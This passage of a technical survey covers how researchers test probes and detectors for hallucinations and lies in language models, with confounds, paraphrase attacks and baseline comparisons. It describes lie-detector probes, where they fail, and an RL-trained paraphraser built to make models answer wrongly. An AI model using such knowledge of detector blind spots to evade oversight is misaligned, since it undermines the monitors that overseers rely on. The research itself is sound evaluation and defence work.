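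The text around a statement can change the direction too. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, retrained probes could still detect truth easily. But for simple facts, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one, and the old probes did much worse at some layers. Even an irrelevant opening ("Green table running bright.") changed the direction, though less.

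Models also differ in how well they handle negation. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that the base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3, which have not been trained to follow instructions, judged negated statements about cities perfectly. The study applies probes trained on plain statements to negated ones, to test whether one direction works for both.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting results from a single frozen probe alongside those from the refitted probes before interpreting any difference as a change in what the model represents. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the two results would be close to 1 and close to 0.

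### Training on questions that force a wrong answer

If a probe can't distinguish truth from a feature that accompanies it, a natural remedy is to add training examples in which the two disagree. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) did this for obedience to instructions. Lie detectors are trained to flag statements that contradict what the model says by default, such as those it makes when playing a conspiracy theorist.

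The experiment started with a probe trained on true and false statements, half of them negated, about cities and Spanish words. Each statement follows a request to state a fact. Only the true statements comply with the request, so the probe could learn to detect compliance rather than truth.

To test for this, they told the model to give its answer in square brackets and asked for 7 + 6. The two prepared answers were "(13)", which is correct but has the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows the format. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.105 despite training on negated statements, so it nearly always scored the wrong answer in square brackets above the correct one in parentheses.

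von Klinski and colleagues then added what they call forced-opposite questions. In one, the instruction is to answer "No" whatever the question, and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both possible answers, with "Yes" labeled as true even though it disobeys the instruction. The model itself gives over 99% of the probability to "No", so the example also separates truth from how likely an answer is. That is another common cue: in the study's role-play data, the true reply was the more probable one in 83% of pairs.

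Forced-opposite questions make up a third of the new training data. If compliance matches truth in the other two thirds, a probe that detects only compliance will be right about 67% of the time, while one that detects truth can be right every time.

| Model | Compliance test, before → after | Role-play test, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.105 → 1.000 | 0.885 → 0.976 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.035 → 0.988 | 0.668 → 0.900 |
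| Gemma 4 31B | 0.044 → 1.000 | 0.215 → 0.988 |

In the role-play test, a true and a false reply to the same question follow the same instruction to play a character, so the label can't be inferred from the prompt. The new probe also trained on a third topic, chemical symbols, but on Llama a version trained without that topic did just as well.

Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the jump on the compliance test isn't surprising, because they designed the training data to remove that pattern. The role-play results are more informative, although there too the false reply is the one that obeys the instruction. An older probe, trained on a much larger set of paired true and false replies, did slightly better than theirs on Gemma 3 (0.934). Another older probe scored at least 0.99 on Gemma 4 in all three of the study's tests for specific cues but only 0.171 on the role-play test, so there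 must be further cues that nobody has identified.

The study kept only questions whose answers the model had shown it knew, so it provides no direct evidence about hallucinations, but its method should also apply to them. A hallucination detector that relies on famous names could be trained on more questions about famous people that the model gets wrong and more about obscure people that it gets right. Finding these is harder than writing forced-opposite questions, because an experimenter can instruct a model to give a wrong answer but can't use instructions to control which facts it has stored.

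## Rewording questions when the model's own answers change too

Haller and colleagues added typos to a true statement about scandium and kept its label as "true". A question has no truth value, so its correctness label depends on the model's answer, which may change when the question is reworded.

Rewording a question can change the model's answer, which makes a drop in a detector's performance hard to interpret. The detector may have relied on the old wording, or the model may have started to make mistakes that the detector doesn't catch. An experimenter therefore has to collect and grade new answers to the reworded questions. Reusing the old labels would penalize a detector for correctly lowering its score on a question the model now gets wrong.

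### How often a rewording spoils a correct answer

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make another model answer wrongly. They started from Qwen2.5-3B and about 7,000 questions from SimpleQuestions that that model had answered correctly.

The training uses reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first, the paraphraser writes several versions of each question, and a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, judges whether each one keeps the original meaning. A version gets 0 points if it changes the meaning. Otherwise it gets 1 point, plus up to 1 more for being different from the other versions.

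In the second stage, Qwen2.5-3B answers each paraphrase and DeepSeek-V3 compares the answer with the reference. A partial match adds 1 point and a clear mismatch adds 2, but if the answer is still right, the paraphrase gets no points at all. The prompt also suggests confusing styles, such as double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language.

Yu and colleagues then tested each of eight models on questions that model had originally answered correctly. The models answered without random sampling, so the same text always produced the same answer. A failure counted only if DeepSeek-V3 accepted the paraphrase as equivalent to the original question. The table gives the share of questions each model got wrong when given one paraphrase, and the share it got wrong on at least one of five paraphrases.

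| Model | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% / 86.7% | 37.6% / 82.2% | 48.0% / 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.8% / 71.1% | 36.5% / 80.9% | 55.1% / 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% / 51.4% | 46.3% / 60.8% | 41.7% / 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% / 26.0% | 8.3% / 17.6% | 6.2% / 14.6% |

These rates come from a deliberate search for wordings that make the model fail, so ordinary paraphrases should cause fewer errors. But the paraphraser doesn't need special training. Given the same prompt without extra training, DeepSeek-V3 wrote paraphrases that made Qwen2.5-7B wrongly answer 50.8% of the TruthfulQA questions it had originally got right, compared with 45.5% for the trained paraphraser.

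The table also leaves out wrong answers that become right. Another experiment in the study covers changes in both directions. Qwen3-8B answered up to eight of its own paraphrases of each SimpleQuestions question. These paraphrases tend to stay close to the original. The model got at least one version right for 40.8% of the questions and every version right for 10.8%. So for 30% of the questions, the correctness label depended on the wording.

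Some of the changed labels may be mistakes. Human annotators judged that 83% of a sample of TruthfulQA paraphrases kept the meaning, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87% of the full set. Yu and colleagues don't report how often the two agreed on individual paraphrases. If one in twenty accepted paraphrases has a different meaning from the original question, those paraphrases could explain most of GPT-5's 6.2% on TruthfulQA, though not Llama's 55.1%.

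On PopQA, the grader required an exact match, so a right answer in different words could count as wrong. In one of the study's examples, the model answers a paraphrased question with "unknown" instead of "Spanish", which is a failure to answer but not a hallucination.

The paraphrases that caused errors were only slightly longer and more complex than the others, and the two groups overlapped heavily, so length alone would be a weak cue. A question-only baseline trained on the paraphrases would be a better check for surface cues.

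Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their paraphrases, paired with the right answers. On reworded SimpleQuestions, the share of questions it got right in every version rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it got right in at least one version fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. The model became more consistent without appearing to learn more facts. How often labels change therefore depends on a model's training, so experimenters need to measure it for each model.

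### What changed labels do to AUROC

Rewording can lower a hallucination detector's AUROC by changing which answers are right. The study didn't test any detectors, so this example is invented. Suppose a detector ranks five right answers above five wrong ones. It orders all 25 right-wrong pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1.0. After rewording, the two top-ranked right answers become wrong. If every score stays the same, each of the three remaining right answers still ranks above the five old wrong answers but below the two new ones. The detector then orders 15 of 21 pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 0.71.

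A detector that responds only to topics or famous names would behave this way, since a good paraphrase keeps both. The 0.71 is a fair measure of how well the detector does on the new answers, but it doesn't show that the new wording disturbed the detector's scores, which didn't change.

Evaluating the detector on all four combinations of old or new scores with old or new labels separates the effect of changed scores from the effect of changed labels. The next table does this for three invented detectors that start from the same ranking. In each case, the same two answers become wrong after the questions are reworded.

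| What the detector does after rewording | Old scores, old labels | Old scores, new labels | New scores, old labels | New scores, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every score the same | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Moves the two newly wrong answers to the bottom | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Moves two answers that are still right to the bottom | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The second detector is perfect on the reworded questions, and the third is worse than guessing. With the old labels, both score 0.60, so reusing those labels would hide the difference.

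The change from the first column to the second is the effect of the labels alone. The change from the second to the fourth is the effect of the new scores, measured against the model's current answers. This second effect is zero for the first detector, +0.29 for the second and −0.48 for the third.

The split depends on whether we change the scores or the labels first, just as it depended on order when subtracting a question-only baseline. If we change the scores first, the second detector loses 0.40 and then gains 0.40 from the new labels. Changing the labels first is more useful here because we then never evaluate a new score against an outdated answer.

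It also helps to look at the questions whose answers became wrong after rewording. The topic and names are the same in both wordings, so they can't explain why a detector's score falls, but strange wording could. If the score falls just as much on equally strange paraphrases that the model still answers correctly, the detector is probably responding to the style.

### A paraphrase test without the original wording

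*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a very large drop after rewording. For each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and another on plausible wrong answers. Linear probes distinguished the hidden states of the two copies almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 at the best layer.

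Zolfaghari then reworded 106 held-out questions in three ways: replacing words, changing the sentence structure, and translating the question into another language and back. The direction learned from the original questions scored between 0.52 and 0.59 on these versions. With so few questions, most of these scores are hard to tell apart from 0.5.

Half of the copies had been trained to give wrong answers, and the label records which training a copy received, not whether it answered a particular question correctly. The test therefore doesn't measure ordinary hallucination detection. Rewording a question can't change the label, so the test resembles the "new scores, old labels" column above.

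The comparison also lacks a control. Zolfaghari compares the scores on paraphrases with the near-perfect scores from the main experiment, but doesn't report a score for the 106 held-out questions in their original wording. The paraphrases differ from the training questions in both content and wording, so either could have caused the drop.

Other results in the study make it unlikely that the new content alone is the cause. When cross-validation kept each question entirely in either training or test data, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.02. Probes trained on TruthfulQA also scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on exam questions from MMLU. A probe that works on high-school chemistry questions would probably not fail just because a few words were replaced. For each model, the three kinds of paraphrase gave scores within 0.02 of one another, even though they change the text in quite different ways.

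A third difference may explain this better. Zolfaghari fine-tuned the models by training adapters, small sets of extra weights, and acknowledges that the adapters in the paraphrase test may have had different settings from those in the main experiment. In a control experiment, probes distinguished two copies fine-tuned on data unrelated to honesty, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The main probes may likewise have learned to recognize a particular pair of adapters. If so, they would work on almost any question, including those in MMLU, but could fail with a new pair.

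Zolfaghari found little overlap between the direction that separated the control copies and the one that separated the honest and dishonest copies. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because each pair of adapters may leave traces in a different direction. Scoring the 106 questions in their original wording with the same adapters would be a much better test.

### Which questions tend to get wrong answers

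In their study of 369,837 questions, Watson and colleagues rated each question's risk by having GPT-4o answer six paraphrases of it. They rated a question "safe" if none of the answers was wrong, "borderline" if one to three were wrong, and "risky" if four or more were.

About 24% of the questions were borderline, so at least that many received both right and wrong answers. But GPT-4o answered with random sampling, so some of these answers would have varied even without rewording.

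The researchers then related the ratings to 17 yes-or-no features, such as whether a question is vague or contains a negation, and to a few numerical ones, such as length. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the feature is associated with a riskier rating. The adjusted difference is the change in the share of questions rated risky, comparing questions that are similar in their other features and dataset. The ranges come from two adjustment methods.

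| Feature | Odds ratio | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | 2.38 | +20 to +21 points |
| Several subordinate clauses | 1.76 | +8 to +10 points |
| Negation | 1.36 | No estimate |
| Irrelevant details | 1.28 | No estimate |
| Pronouns with no clear referent | 1.24 | +6 to +7 points |
| Words with several meanings | 1.10 | +1 to +2 points |
| Rare words | 1.10 | +1 to +2 points |
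| Names of people, places or works | 1.01 | 0 points |
| Superlatives | 0.90 | −3 points |
| Clear purpose | 0.85 | No estimate |
| Answerable | 0.33 | No estimate |

Some features have no estimate because too few questions were comparable. For example, 93% of the questions were answerable, and the rest differed from them in many other ways.

The odds ratios come from a model that includes only features of the questions, so they also reflect differences between datasets and task formats. For example, longer questions were less risky across all the data, with a correlation of −0.27, but among open-ended questions, risk rose with length. The overall correlation is probably negative because some tasks supply a passage containing the answer, which makes the prompt both longer and easier. Adding words to a trivia question wouldn't make it easier in the same way.

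The adjusted differences are better evidence, but they still compare different questions. Vague questions may be about harder facts in ways that the 17 features don't capture. Another problem is that GPT-4o both labeled the features and answered the questions. Its label for "answerable" partly depends on whether the answer is widely known, so the label may reflect which facts GPT-4o has stored.

Rewriting can also change a question's meaning. Watson and colleagues give "Tell me about Tesla" as an example of a vague request, and asking for a five-point summary of Tesla's earnings call for the last quarter of 2024 as an example of a specific one. These requests have different correct answers, so a lower error rate on the second wouldn't show that better wording had reduced errors on the first.

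Watson and colleagues warn against treating their correlations as causal, but they recommend three kinds of rewriting: adding details such as a time or place, stating the purpose, and clarifying words with several meanings. Their adjusted results support only the first well. The difference for words with several meanings is tiny, and they give no estimate for a clear purpose.

### What happened when researchers rewrote the questions

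In an earlier study from the same research group, *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation*, Cho, Watson and colleagues (2025) did change the questions and measure the results. They applied five rewriting strategies to questions from 13 datasets, with GPT-4o as the model. They also trained contextual bandits, algorithms that choose a strategy for each question based on 17 features of the question and learn from the score of the resulting answer.

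The score runs from 0 to 1. An answer gets 0.6 if an LLM judge marks it right, and up to 0.4 for its overlap with the reference text. The table gives the average score over about 1,050 questions per dataset, and how often rewriting the question scored higher than leaving it alone.

| Strategy | Total score | Better than no rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 729 | – |
| Paraphrase every question | 732 | 44.9% |
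| Simplify every question | 730 | 50.1% |
| Resolve vague references in every question | 714 | 42.4% |
| Clarify terms in every question | 712 | 38.2% |
| Add detail to every question | 639 | 27.2% |
| Best learned choice for each question | 819 | 87.5% |

When Cho and colleagues resolved vague references or added detail in every question, both changes did worse than no rewriting, even though the correlations suggested they would help. These changes could still help with vague questions, but a correlation across different questions isn't enough to predict the effect of rewriting one.

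The 87.5% for the learned choice is a win rate, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy improved or hallucinations fell. Even when both answers are right, the rewritten question wins if its answer shares slightly more words with the reference. The average score per question rose from about 0.69 to 0.78. If the rise came entirely from the judge's verdicts, accuracy would have risen by about 14 percentage points, which is a worthwhile gain.

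The questions were also unusually sensitive to wording. Cho and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4o answered correctly as originally worded but got wrong in one to three of five paraphrases. They then started from one of the paraphrases. Writing another plain paraphrase is like drawing at random from the same group of wordings, so it makes sense that paraphrasing every question hardly changed the total.

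When questions kept their original benchmark wording, the bandits nearly always chose not to rewrite them. Cho and colleagues infer that GPT-4o had memorized the benchmark questions. But if these runs also used only questions that GPT-4o got right as originally worded, rewriting could have improved little.

These results suggest that rewriting a whole question set in one style is risky when testing detectors. Adding detail to every question, for example, could lower the model's accuracy as well as remove cues. Researchers should report the model's accuracy before and after rewriting alongside the four AUROCs.

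### Using related questions as a signal

How a model's answers vary across related questions might help show how reliable an answer is. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a score based on how well a model answers questions about neighboring facts. For a question about who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, these might be questions about the same mathematician's career.

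Let p₀ be the share of sampled answers to the main question that are right, and p₁ to pₘ the shares for its m neighbors. The score is

p₀ · (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ)^(1/m)

Suppose the model always gets the main question right and answers four neighbors correctly 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time. The product of the four neighbor rates is 0.36 and its fourth root is 0.77, so the score is 0.77. If the model always gets even one neighbor wrong, the score is zero.

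Xu and colleagues built a set of 2,000 facts with about eight checked neighbors each. They took the facts that a model got right every time or almost every time and ranked them by this score. The models then answered again after reading messages designed to mislead them, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Across four models, accuracy in the main test of this kind was 71% to 77% for the lowest-scoring 35% of facts and 81% to 88% for the highest-scoring 35%.

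So the neighbors show something about an answer's stability that repeating the same question doesn't. The difference was about 10 to 12 points for each model, which is useful but far from a clean separation.

Calculating p₀ requires the correct answer to the main question, so this is not yet a hallucination detector. A usable version could drop p₀ and rely on neighbors with known answers, but Xu and colleagues didn't test whether that would distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This version would also take a lot of computation, since they sampled ten answers for each neighbor, or nearly 80 per fact.

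Such a detector would need a question-only baseline too, since a high score might show little more than that the subject is famous.

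## Holding the question constant and measuring what hidden states add

Answers to the same question share its topic, format and length, as well as how famous its subject is. An experimenter can therefore remove all these cues by sampling several answers to one question and testing whether a detector can tell the right ones from the wrong ones. This also removes any cues in the question that nobody has identified.

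### How to score a detector within questions

The model answers each question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a grader marks each answer right or wrong. The experimenter calculates AUROC separately for each question, comparing its right answers with its wrong ones, and then averages the results. As Bulut points out, a detector that uses only the question must get exactly 0.5, because it gives every answer to a question the same score and so every comparison is a tie.

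Questions that the model always or never answers correctly drop out, because they have no such pairs. If each answer has probability p of being right, a question with n sampled answers stays in with probability

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If four answers to a question are sampled independently, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong answer is 88% when the model gets the question right half the time, but only 19% when it gets it right 95% of the time.

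*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) both give each remaining question equal weight. An alternative is to pool the within-question pairs from all questions. Suppose a detector orders 15 of 25 pairs correctly on a question with five right and five wrong answers, and all 9 pairs on a question with nine right answers and one wrong one. Equal weights give (0.60 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.80, while pooling gives 24 / 34 = 0.71. With equal weights, half of the result depends on the second question's single wrong answer.

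A probe trained on answers to many questions may learn mainly which questions are hard. It may then fail to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, even if the hidden states contain the information to do so. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of models that refine a whole passage over several steps, addresses this by subtracting each problem's average hidden state from the states of its answers before fitting the probe. This leaves only the differences between answers to the same problem.

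### High scores that disappear within questions

Many experiments on predicting success early use only one answer per problem. Each right-wrong pair then comes from two different problems, so the AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks problems. Bulut rebuilt one published probe of this kind, which predicts from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning whether the final answer will be right. After four tokens, the rebuilt probe scored 0.849 across problems and 0.496 within them. On 192,000 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a difficulty score that ignored the answer's text reached 0.873. A probe that Bulut aimed at differences within problems had only a small average advantage, mostly from three problems that the model rarely failed.

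One common estimate of a question's difficulty is the share of right answers among the model's other attempts. This estimate gives a within-question AUROC of 0 instead of 0.5, because wrong answers always score higher than right ones. For example, if six of ten answers are right, each right answer has five right ones among the other nine, and each wrong answer has six.

Confidence scores are also better at ranking questions than at ranking answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues tested four such scores on five reasoning models, using competition mathematics and difficult science questions. In all 20 combinations of model and score, the within-question AUROC was lower than the chance that, of two questions, the one the model gets right more often has the higher average confidence. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four scores were close to guessing within questions.

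Signs of a question's difficulty appear early in the response, while the weaker signs that one answer is better than another are concentrated near the end. Zhou and colleagues used early confidence to decide how many answers to sample and late confidence to weight the votes among them. This method reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a plain vote among 256 answers, and generated only 17.6% as many tokens. The savings came from the information about difficulty, so a confidence score can be very useful even if it isn't good at picking the right answer.

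### A looped model on logic puzzles

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin found a clearer signal within questions. A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times. The experiment used Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times. In each logic puzzle, the model used given facts and rules to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

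Kirin sampled four answers per puzzle and trained a linear probe on the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. The test used only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then. Two baseline features were the average and lowest log-probability of those tokens. For the second set of puzzles, which contained only the harder kinds, Kirin added features of the question: its length, which option was correct, and the numbers of proof steps, variables, facts and rules.

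| Comparison | Baseline | Hidden states | Both | Gain from hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, across questions, token probabilities only | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | +0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second set, across questions, token probabilities only | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | +0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second set, across questions, with question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | +0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
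| Second set, within questions, with question features | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.69 | +0.17 (by subtraction) |

The gain of 0.243 is not a within-question result. It comes from comparing answers to different questions, with a baseline that has no information about difficulty. Once the baseline includes question features, the gain is 0.053 and its interval includes zero. Not all of that drop is due to the new features, because Kirin also changed how the inputs were combined. The old method compressed the baseline features together with 24,576 hidden-state numbers, which left the baseline features almost no weight. This is why "both" equals "hidden states" in the first two rows.

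Whether the interval around the 0.053 gain excludes zero also depends on how the puzzles are divided for cross-validation. It did in 16 of 31 random divisions, and the gain ranged from 0.052 to 0.064 across all 31. Kirin treats the result as unresolved.

When comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe ranked the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%). These pairs came from only 43 puzzles, but the result was similar (71%) in a larger group of 237 pairs. Puzzle difficulty can't explain this, because it is the same for both answers in a pair.

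A likely explanation is that the wrong answers were rushed. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe was right on 76% of those pairs and on 52% of the rest. A classifier using only word and character counts from the prompt and the same 48 tokens matched the probe on the 73 pairs, at 75%. So the probe may be picking up signs of rushing that are already visible in the text, rather than an internal signal that the answer will be wrong.

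The result hasn't been easy to repeat elsewhere. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on grade-school mathematics and 57% with a closely related model, and both intervals included 50%.

### What a within-question test leaves out

Whether a model has stored a fact is also the same for every answer to a given question. Comparing answers to the same question therefore removes this information about the model along with the surface cues.

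A detector that reads the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model writes anything, gets the same vector every time the model answers that question, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. Suppose the model gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace correctly ten times out of ten and makes up a minor state senator's birthplace ten times out of ten. A detector that recognized the missing fact would separate the two cases perfectly, but both questions would be excluded from the test because neither has a mix of correct and incorrect answers.

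Within-question tests work well for checking whether a detector can choose between several answers, but they cannot show whether the model's hidden state indicated, before it answered, that it lacked the fact. Experimenters who want to study that have to compare different questions and deal with surface cues in some other way.

Kirin also made this comparison. On the second set of puzzles, adding the hidden state at the end of the prompt to the question features raised the AUROC by 0.026, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.058. The puzzles test reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about missing facts.

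### Adding hidden states to a combined baseline

A question-only baseline such as the AQE leaves out everything the model writes. Li and colleagues built a broader baseline and measured how much hidden states improve it. They trained separate classifiers on five kinds of information: the identity of the answer, its surface form, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation, such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. Another classifier combined the five scores. They then added a sixth score, from a probe on the hidden states, and compared results with and without it on the same test items.

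They used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and has to recall its catalogue identifier. An answer is wrong if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task is multiple choice.

The last column below divides the gain over the baseline by the largest gain possible, as Ashuach and colleagues do with their margins. In the last row, the baseline also includes Llama's full written response.

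| Task and model | Baseline | Hidden states | Both | Gain | Share of room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | +0.002 | 14% |
| Identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | +0.004 | 14% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | +0.029 | 16% |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | +0.060 | 24% |
| Same, with full response | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | +0.039 | 17% |

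The probe alone scores much higher on identifiers than on multiple choice, but it adds much less to the baseline on identifiers. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identity of the identifier reaches 0.983. The label depends on whether the identifier exists, and the same identifiers can appear in the training and test data, so the classifier can learn which ones are real. With a baseline of 0.989, even a perfect detector could add only 0.011. Relative to the room for improvement, the gains on the two tasks are fairly similar, especially when the baseline includes Llama's full response.

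A weak baseline makes the gain from hidden states look larger. When Li and colleagues removed the generation signals from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline, its AUROC fell to 0.568 and the gain from hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257. But the combined detector's AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.825. A gain is therefore nearly meaningless when reported without its baseline and final score.

A small gain over this baseline doesn't show that the probe relies on cues in the question, because token probabilities and agreement between answers may contain the same information from the model as the hidden states. The gain is a good guide to whether a developer who already has the outputs should also use the hidden states. Testing whether the detector uses anything beyond the question requires a question-only baseline.

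These comparisons can give very different results. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its hidden states scored 0.964, compared with 0.759 for word overlap and 0.642 for a separate text encoder.

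The model's output scores already reflected much of the knowledge that it seemed not to express. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no", with no training, reached 0.887. The model favored "yes" every time, but less strongly when the conclusion was invalid. Hidden states added only 0.076 to this result, and 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family.

Hidden states added more (0.118) when Villuri and colleagues asked models to track short paths on a grid. But in ordinary text generation, a baseline that used ten features of the visible answer matched or beat the probes when they applied both to new data. These results are a strong reason to compare any probe with the model's output as well as with the question.

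### Regressing out prompt length

Sometimes an experimenter suspects a particular cue and can try to subtract it from the hidden states. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Carlo Di Cicco did this for prompt length on 444 programming tasks. Each hidden state from Qwen3-4B had 2,560 entries. For each entry h, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to its relationship with the prompt length L in the training data and kept the remainder:

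h′ = h − (a + b · L)

A new probe trained on these remainders scored 0.842, not far below the original's 0.88, so the original probe doesn't depend only on a linear effect of length.

The subtraction can miss other effects of length. Suppose an entry is high for very short and very long prompts and low for those in between. The fitted line will be almost flat, so subtracting it hardly changes the entry, and a probe can still use the entry to recognize unusual lengths. Di Cicco partly checked for this by training three models on length alone, all more flexible than the simple length baseline. None beat the baseline's 0.66, so length alone probably can't predict much better than that on these tasks.

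The larger problem is that regression removes only a cue that someone has named and measured. The tasks range from easy to hard, and a description can reveal a task's difficulty through its vocabulary or the kind of algorithm it calls for. Di Cicco didn't train a classifier on the full problem text, so we can't tell how much of the 0.842 such cues explain. If long tasks really are harder for the model, regressing out length may also remove some of the model's own information about their difficulty.

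### Using a second model as a control

Another approach is to test whether a second model can predict the first one's behavior equally well. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) developed a version of this test for models that answer questions about themselves. They fine-tuned Llama 70B to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as an answer's second character or whether a number would be even. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same kind of examples of Llama's behavior.

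Llama was 17 percentage points more accurate at predicting its own behavior than GPT-4o was at predicting Llama's, even though GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. This suggests that Llama's predictions drew on more than the prompt and its past behavior. In another experiment, the researchers changed a model's behavior with further fine-tuning, and its predictions followed the new behavior rather than the old. But models were poor at predicting longer outputs, such as stories, and the training didn't carry over to related tasks involving self-knowledge. Predicting the second character of an answer is also very different from predicting whether a fact is correct.

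Ashuach and colleagues applied the idea to correctness, using the probes on other models' hidden states described earlier. This design suits hallucination prediction because the input to every probe comes only from the question, before any answer exists. If another model's hidden state predicts correctness just as well, the score is no evidence that the probe uses information specific to the model under test.

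Even an advantage on ordinary test sets can be misleading. Gemma's own probe had a small lead of about 0.02 on all three factual datasets, but Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' correctness. This suggests that Gemma represents questions better in general.

The comparison is more informative on disputed questions, where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own probe had almost no advantage in the early layers but a reliable one from about layers 10 to 15 onwards, as we would expect if the probe detects whether the model is retrieving a stored fact. At the best layer, the advantage ranged from 0.030 to 0.081 for the three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On grade-school arithmetic, the outside probes did better at most layers.

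## Cues that remain in the answers, the grading and word associations

Some datasets supply one right and one wrong answer to each question. A question-only baseline can only score 0.5 on such a dataset, even if the answers contain surface cues such as differences in length or style. The grading method can also favor answers of a certain form. Even without these cues, a detector can fail because the model has learned an association that makes it confident in a wrong answer.

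### Answers written in advance

Suppose a dataset asks which city hosted the 1936 Summer Olympics and supplies two answers, "Berlin" and "The 1936 Summer Olympics took place in Munich." If the dataset's wrong answers are usually full sentences, a detector can score well just by flagging the longer answer.

HaluEval has a similar problem. Seo and colleagues had LLaMA-3 answer its questions, but the dataset also includes its own answers. *HaluEval* (2023), which introduced the dataset, reports that ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers from two kinds of instruction and that a filter kept the more difficult ones. The correct answers come from elsewhere, so the two groups can differ in style. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers grade answers, found that HaluEval's hallucinated answers tend to be longer than the correct ones.

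Prewritten answers may also lead a probe to detect that a text is false or oddly worded, rather than that the model lacks a fact. The model reads an answer it might never have written, and the label is the same for every model, as with the true and false statements about scandium.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, running all 22 on Llama 3.3 70B and a few on 11 other models. It classifies HaluEval, TruthfulQA, MedHallu (medical questions) and a set of legal questions as having prewritten answers, and RAGTruth and HaluBench as having freely generated ones.

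To measure cues in the answers, they used a text control that has no access to the model:

score = cosine similarity of (TF-IDF of the hallucinated answer, TF-IDF of the reference answer)

The cosine is 1 if the two answers use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. The control scored 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

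These scores are hard to interpret. Taken literally, the formula gives one number per pair of answers, so it can't separate the right answer from the wrong one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu may have compared each answer with the reference instead, but then a right answer would score high almost by definition. Either way, the control needs the reference answer, which a real detector doesn't have. A fairer control would be a classifier trained on the answers alone, like the hypothesis-only models in natural language inference.

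The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B. DRIFT, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduce, averages the answer's hidden states at four layers and trains a logistic regression on the differences between layers. SAPLMA is an older probe that reads the last token at one layer. "Activation variance" measures how much the hidden states vary over ten sampled answers, and "answer expectation" compares the hidden states before and after the answer.

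| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text control | 0.98 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Answer expectation | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| PRISM (probe with an added prompt about truth) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

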